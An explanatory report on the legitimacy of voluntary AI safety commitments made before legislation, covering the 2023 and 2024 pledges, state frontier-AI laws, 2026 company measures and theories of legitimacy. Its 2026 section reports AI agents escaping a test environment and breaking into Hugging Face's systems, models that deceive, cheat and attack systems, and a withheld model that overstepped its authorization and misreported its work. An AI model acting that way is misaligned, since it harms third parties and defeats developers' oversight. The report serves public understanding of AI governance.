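# The legitimacy of voluntary AI safety commitments adopted before legislation

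## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and what law already exists?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to test, restrict or report on their own systems. A promise counts as voluntary when no statute requires it and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. A company that breaks such a promise may still be liable under general law, such as the rules against misleading consumers.

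Most of the commitments come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The commitments mainly address the severe dangers of models that help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act outside their operators' control. When companies began making such commitments together in 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force on frontier models.

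### Three kinds of commitment

A unilateral measure is a restraint that one company places on itself, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities adopted in 2023. A joint measure is a restraint or standard that competing companies agree on among themselves. For example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety practices, in July 2023. A negotiated pledge is a set of commitments that companies make to a government without legislation, as seven American companies did at the White House that month.

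The kinds of commitment differ in who must agree to change them. A company can change a unilateral commitment on its own. Changing a joint commitment requires the consent of competitors, and competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may face antitrust problems. A negotiated pledge involves government officials, who can press for more than the companies would have offered but act without a vote of the legislature.

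In practice these kinds of commitment overlap. The White House pledge included a promise to establish or join a forum for shared standards, and the Frontier Model Forum followed within days. A later pledge, made at a summit in Seoul, committed each signatory to publish its own safety policy.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they undertook to:

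1. test major new models by deliberately trying to make them do harm ("red-teaming"), using people inside and outside the company;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties;
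5. develop watermarks or other means for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises vary widely in strength. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but it is much harder to establish that a company has "prioritized" a line of research. The eighth item does not restrict what companies do. The red-teaming promise is the most detailed, covering biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models' ability to copy themselves.

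The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore did not apply to the models people were already using.

From the start, the companies and the administration presented the arrangement as temporary. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the pledge a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

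However, the expiry clause does not specify who decides when regulation covers the same issues, or whether a law in one state or in Europe would be enough to trigger it.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments secured a wider pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the White House group, along with Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. The number of signatories later reached 20, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. The G7 countries had issued a parallel code for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima Code of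 Conduct, in 2023.

The full text, which an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House undertakings in a single paragraph as "current best practices". What it adds is a procedure for severe risks. Each company is to:

- assess the risks of a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
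- set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one.

The last step contains the strongest promise in either document. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

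That promise depends on the company's own judgments. The company chooses the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards suffice. Accountability is one of the pledge's three headings, but the only paragraph under it covers roles, resources and governance inside the company. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in scrutiny. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

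Several supporters of the pledge saw it as incomplete. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the UK government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

### Safety frameworks

The signatories promised to set all this out in safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes the core of a framework as specific risk assessments and safeguards that are triggered when a system reaches a high-risk capability threshold.

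For example, a company worried about biological weapons might write a framework that defines the dangerous capability as giving a person with no training in biology real help in making such a weapon. The company then tests each new model for that capability. If a model has it, the company must delay release until it has added the protections defined in the framework, such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights.

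METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, made an early comparison of three companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found most of these parts in all three. Each policy set conditions for halting development and deployment, and provided for evaluations that try to draw out everything a model can do, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies were much weaker on outside oversight, expressing only an intention to explore it. The companies also kept the right to update their policies as they learned more. That is sensible in a young science, but it also allows a company to loosen a rule when the rule starts to restrict what it can do.

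### What binds developers in December 2026

Whether a commitment came before legislation depends on the date, the place and the subject of the promise. No statute required companies to publish safety frameworks in 2023, but California law now requires large developers to keep theirs up to date. That law had been in force for almost nine months when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026.

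California's SB 53 was the first US statute specifically on frontier AI safety. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, he presented it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents to the state. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

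New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act centers on "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a weapon of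 mass destruction, a cyberattack without human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its law adds a yearly audit by an independent outside party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audits will not begin until January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

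All three laws require developers to have a safety framework, a type of document that companies invented and first adopted voluntarily. The developer still writes it. In New York, the framework must cover listed subjects, including risk assessment, safeguards, security and outside evaluation, and the developer must follow it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state's Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes the company's commitments legally enforceable, though the company still decides much of their content.

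In the European Union, the AI Act places legal duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and further duties on providers of the most advanced ones. A voluntary code of practice followed in July 2025, which providers may sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Companies that do not sign must prove their compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

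The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these providers only on August 2, 2026. These powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and ordering corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

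The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless created "essentially a national framework". That may prove right, but as of December 2026 only California's law is in force. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points to another difficulty, which is that the state laws overlap but don't match.

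| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties of large frontier developers | Highest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | The Paypers; Steptoe |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | National Law Review |
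| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The Paypers; Latham & Watkins |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model providers since August 2, 2026 | Document models; assess and reduce systemic risks; the code of practice is an optional way to show compliance | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini; European Commission |
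| US federal law | No general statute on frontier AI | None specific to frontier models | None | |

Even where a statute applies, authorities depend heavily on what companies tell them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said at the time of the Seoul summit that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. New York has since set up a state research center to test AI systems because, Governor Hochul said, the stakes are too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". But the center can study only what the companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

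Governments keep turning to frontier developers to write the rules because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how the safeguards fail. The difficulty is that developers also create the danger and profit from the activity that the rules would restrain.

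## What emergency measures did AI companies adopt in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

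Over the next four months, AI companies paused training, withheld a model and signed a new pledge at the White House, and one company opened its offices to outside evaluators. No US statute in force required any of these steps.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the employees' phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that strayed just as far from its developers' intentions could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds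 of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study those failures directly. Amodei argued that an extra year or two, if spent on this research before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

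The plan had three parts. Each frontier developer would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to its systems and practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei said some of these would be legally challenging without government support. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators and left the other two parts to collective action.

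Rival chief executives soon replied. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, as the blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Embedded evaluators were the only part of it that a second company specifically promised to adopt.

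Governments were less receptive. Alberto reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. For the time being, the companies were limited to measures they could take themselves.

Critics doubted that AI companies should be the ones to take these measures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. A leading company does have an interest in a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, though the embedded evaluators burdened Anthropic before any other company.

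### OpenAI's pause and the model it withheld

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, but Jain described a trade-off between persisting at difficult tasks and staying within instructions.

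Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model and for its earlier pauses, but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection holds even if the company decides well, because nothing obliges it to decide the same way next time. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they had to rely on the company to know the test results and how strict the standard for release was. OpenAI also decided for itself to release a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

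### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The day after OpenAI's announcement, six executives signed the Accord with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 pledge.

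The commitments fit on one page. In the clauses that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agrees to:

1. run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
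2. empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls work;
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and see that the company fixes what they find.

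The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. The only remark on legislation that The Western Journal quotes is that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. In 2023 the companies said their promises would last until regulation arrived. The Accord has no such end point, and its signatories committed themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

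The effect of the third and fourth clauses depends largely on how a company reads them. An auditor might check only that staff followed their procedures, while an evaluator might test the models themselves, and the word "or" lets the company choose between them. A board committee's independence also depends on who controls the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares.

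The Accord contains no penalties and names no enforcer or auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass quite different examinations. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and no clause obliges the company to publish their findings, so the public may never learn that an audit went badly unless a law requires disclosure. The Accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to give up a model that safeguards cannot make safe enough.

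The Accord also contains no commitment to pacing. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration had seemed to favor closer scrutiny in June, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent move in the other direction.

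The main argument for the Accord is that it brought in Meta, which had stayed out of the European code of practice, and xAI, which had signed only part of it. Both have now promised outside assessment and board oversight, at least on paper. Anthropic already had outside reviewers and took on few new duties. Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the leaders of every major American lab had accepted several layers of review.

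The promises became more definite on December 3, when officials met representatives of the six companies. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

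Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, and the auditors should be in place a year before Illinois begins to require audits. But the minimum standards are internal, and the White House statement left their content to the companies.

Wider consultation came only after the signing. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, which is to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and AI companies, and to report within 120 days. The report is therefore due by around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' own standards.

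### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic carried out its September promise on October 15. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

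METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. It can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. At the lowest level, organizations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

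METR had already examined several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and the company had planned an independent METR review of two incidents before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October, METR's access became continuous, and it no longer needed permission to publish.

METR has since published a finding that is in tension with a call to slow down. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

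In practice, the commitment has narrowed. thezvi praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for making it, but judged that they were not providing the full employee-like access they had promised, because they also had intellectual property to protect. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, who are there by law, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

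### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day bar

Anthropic twice disclosed, to different audiences, that it had delayed training its next model. In a stock market filing published on October 26, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its defenses against theft of model weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Anthropic put the delay at more than a month and warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

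On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. The two accounts appear to describe the same decision. Amodei gave improved alignment as a further reason for the delay and said that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

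Amodei also said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, which makes it a precaution taken to meet a higher standard. By contrast, Anthropic had earlier suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments after models broke into outside systems during tests, NDTV reported.

Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

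Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is sufficient, and it kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on November 9. The commentary still accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is therefore better documented than most voluntary measures, though all the documents come from the company.

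Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay was announced, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

Amodei's second essay also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and it addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than the training delay does. The exemption is its weak point because research on how models learn can serve both safety and capability, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

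The 14-day bar goes further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. thezvi read the company's October filing to mean that it would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise limit its pace unilaterally.

### Who controls the measures

The measures differ more in how new they were than in who controls them.

| Measure | Who decided | Outsiders consulted | Who can end or change it | New or already practiced |
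|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training, September | OpenAI | None reported | OpenAI | Safety frameworks already set conditions for halting development |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | None reported | OpenAI | Already practiced: Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June |
| The Accord, September | Six companies and President Trump | No public consultation reported before signing | Any company can stop complying without a penalty under the Accord | Internal controls and outside testing were old; a joint promise of board oversight and outside checks on the controls was new |
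| Embedded evaluators, October | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR | Anthropic or METR | METR's reviews were old; continuous access and free publication were new |
| Delay in pretraining, disclosed in October | Anthropic | None reported | Anthropic | Similar to OpenAI's pause |
| 14-day bar, November | Anthropic | None reported | Anthropic | New, as an experiment |

State law could make some of these measures harder to abandon. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, a company that wrote a 14-day bar into its safety framework would be legally required to follow it. Amodei has said Anthropic hopes to formalize its steps over time. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own older safety policy. A company with two documents can put its more demanding promises in the one the law does not cover.

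### Proposals for common limits

On November 30 Amodei and OpenAI each proposed rules that would apply to every frontier developer. They disagreed about who should make them.

Amodei wanted legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models, and regulators could block training or release. The law would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, several times longer than the wait Anthropic had imposed on itself. The law would also hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match.

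Amodei added that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". By that standard, Anthropic's own measures are a stopgap. Mowshowitz supported most of the plan but doubted that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them.

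OpenAI proposed shared standards for AI developers. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore called for limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

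Such limits require a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI wanted the test at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

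Altman called this a "high-level idea" and wrote that society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The proposal contains no procedure for deciding this. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be set, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, and that it gave governments no specific role. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare across companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

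Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. A developer could make its models more capable without going below that minimum, for example by using step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI reports that Amodei nonetheless welcomed the measure as a step toward a common metric.

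## What makes a rule made by private companies legitimate?

Amodei wanted legislatures to set common limits on AI, while OpenAI proposed that developers agree on them. Choosing between the two proposals requires a view about who has the right to make such rules, which political theorists treat as a question of legitimacy.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. People might trust a company that has no right to decide for them. Opinion surveys measure only legitimacy in the sociological sense.

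Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a flawed institution can still deserve support, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress toward it. Critics of such an institution should try to reform it rather than reject it outright. A legitimate institution also gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. For example, people who have agreed to follow the rules of a club have some reason to follow even a rule they find pointless.

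Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that there is no meaningful authority where participants decide each time whether to go along. By that measure, many voluntary commitments are hardly rules. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework is in roughly that position. This makes its commitment weaker, but the company is also claiming less power over anyone else.

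### How much authority does a company claim?

Bernstein points out that legitimacy concerns only the authority that an institution actually claims. A body that governs one subject for members who agreed to join has less to justify than a state does. Applied to AI companies, this suggests that the need for justification grows with a rule's effects on people outside the company:

- A company that restrains itself needs little authority. Anthropic's 14-day bar, for example, restricts no other company.
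- Competitors who set terms for a market need more. If the leading developers adopted a common limit on capability and made business partners insist on it, a new company would face a rule that it had no part in making.
- Companies whose rules settle what risk everyone bears need the most. Under the Seoul commitments each company decides what level of risk would be intolerable, and a mistake could kill people who have never used its products.

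The number of companies involved in making a rule is a poor guide to how much authority they need. A company adopts its safety framework alone, but the danger threshold in it affects the whole public.

A serious objection to treating self-restraint as a private matter is that every restraint by a frontier developer is also a decision about public safety, because the company chooses how much risk to leave. When Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks rather than six months, for example, it was deciding how much safety work to finish before creating a more capable model.

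Defenders of a voluntary safety measure can reply that the risk would be larger without it. The risk comes from the company's ability to build powerful models, which it would have anyway, and no one needs permission to be more careful.

The reply justifies holding back, but not going ahead afterward. A driver who slows from 70 to 50 miles an hour outside a school makes the street safer, but does not gain a right to drive at 50.

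The reply also compares the measure only with doing nothing. Buchanan and Keohane's comparison is stricter: an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits without excessive transition costs. A voluntary measure therefore has to compare well with an effective law if a legislature could pass one in time. Otherwise, comparing it with no measure is fair.

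### Participation, process and results

Two of the standard ways to justify a binding decision come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who based them on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he explains that decisions have input legitimacy when they express what citizens want, and output legitimacy when they serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve alone, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation.

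Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between citizens' demands and the final policy. A process has throughput legitimacy if it is efficient, if outsiders can see how it works and take part in consultations, and if the people who run it answer for what they do.

AI companies' strongest claim to legitimacy rests on output, because they know more than regulators about their models and can stop a training run within days. But Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy requires both competence and protections, such as individual rights, independent courts and elections, that stop rulers from using their power for their own benefit. A company might measure risk very well and still set its danger threshold at the level that suits its sales. Without some check on that, good results are weaker evidence of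 legitimacy than they appear.

The companies have a weak claim to input legitimacy. Six executives and a president agreed to the Accord, with no reported public consultation beforehand. The signatories can hardly object to its terms, and Scharpf cites a Roman legal maxim that people who have consented to something cannot claim that it wronged them. The maxim does not apply to the millions of people who bear the risk and never consented.

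Many of the measures of 2026, such as embedded evaluators, external auditors and board committees, improved throughput, the quality of the process by which a company makes and checks its decisions. Schmidt, writing about the European Union, argues that strong results can partly make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that a good process cannot make up for a failure in either. A corrupt or biased process discredits both. If the same is true of companies, outside evaluators can expose a bad safety rule but cannot supply the public participation it lacked.

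Scharpf writes that self-governing associations such as labor unions and professional bodies depend either on voluntary compliance or on the state to enforce their rules. New York's RAISE Act will let the state enforce a large developer's safety framework. The framework also gains some input legitimacy, because an elected legislature decided which subjects it must cover.

Environmental regulation is the closest parallel. In *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) describe how private schemes multiplied where governments had failed to regulate. They consider certification the strongest type, because it tracks responsibly produced goods along the supply chain and lets the market reward them. Bernstein adds that private environmental and social schemes face much stricter demands to be democratic and deliberative than governments' own international arrangements.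 Affected groups increasingly expect to take part in these schemes or to hold them to account in some other way.

AI developers have adopted voluntary rules for a similar reason, the absence of law, but so far with much less participation. The market is also a weaker check, because a shopper can choose certified wood, but a person at risk from an engineered virus cannot avoid it by choosing a different chatbot.

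### A standard for institutions that voters cannot remove

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules for people who cannot vote them out. AI developers raise the same difficulty, although Buchanan and Keohane were not writing about companies.

"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) rejects three simple standards for judging whether an institution is legitimate. The consent of states is not enough, because many states are undemocratic and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak state may have no real choice about joining an institution, and the institution's officials keep wide discretion after the state joins. Worldwide democracy would require a global political community that does not exist.

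Their own standard combines several conditions:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in violating basic human rights ("minimal moral acceptability").
- It brings benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed ("comparative benefit").
- Its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals ("integrity").
- Outsiders can get enough reliable information to judge all this, and can challenge the institution's goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

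Human rights, comparative benefit and integrity are matters of degree, and an institution that satisfies more of them has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane also allow that an institution that fails on one or two of them might still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. Companies that adopt rules in an emergency before there is legislation can appeal to this exception, but they then have to show that they are correcting the faults in those rules.

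The condition about information matters most in practice, since outsiders cannot see inside a company. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to someone buying a used car. If the seller will not let a mechanic examine it, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Anthropic has let METR inspect it and publish the findings. The Accord does not oblige any company to publish its auditor's findings, so the public could remain as uninformed as the car buyer.

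Who receives the information also matters. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, whose interests differ from those of the people affected by its decisions. AI companies have a similar problem with shareholders. For example, Anthropic told investors about its training delay a month before Amodei's essay announced it.

### Accountability and domination

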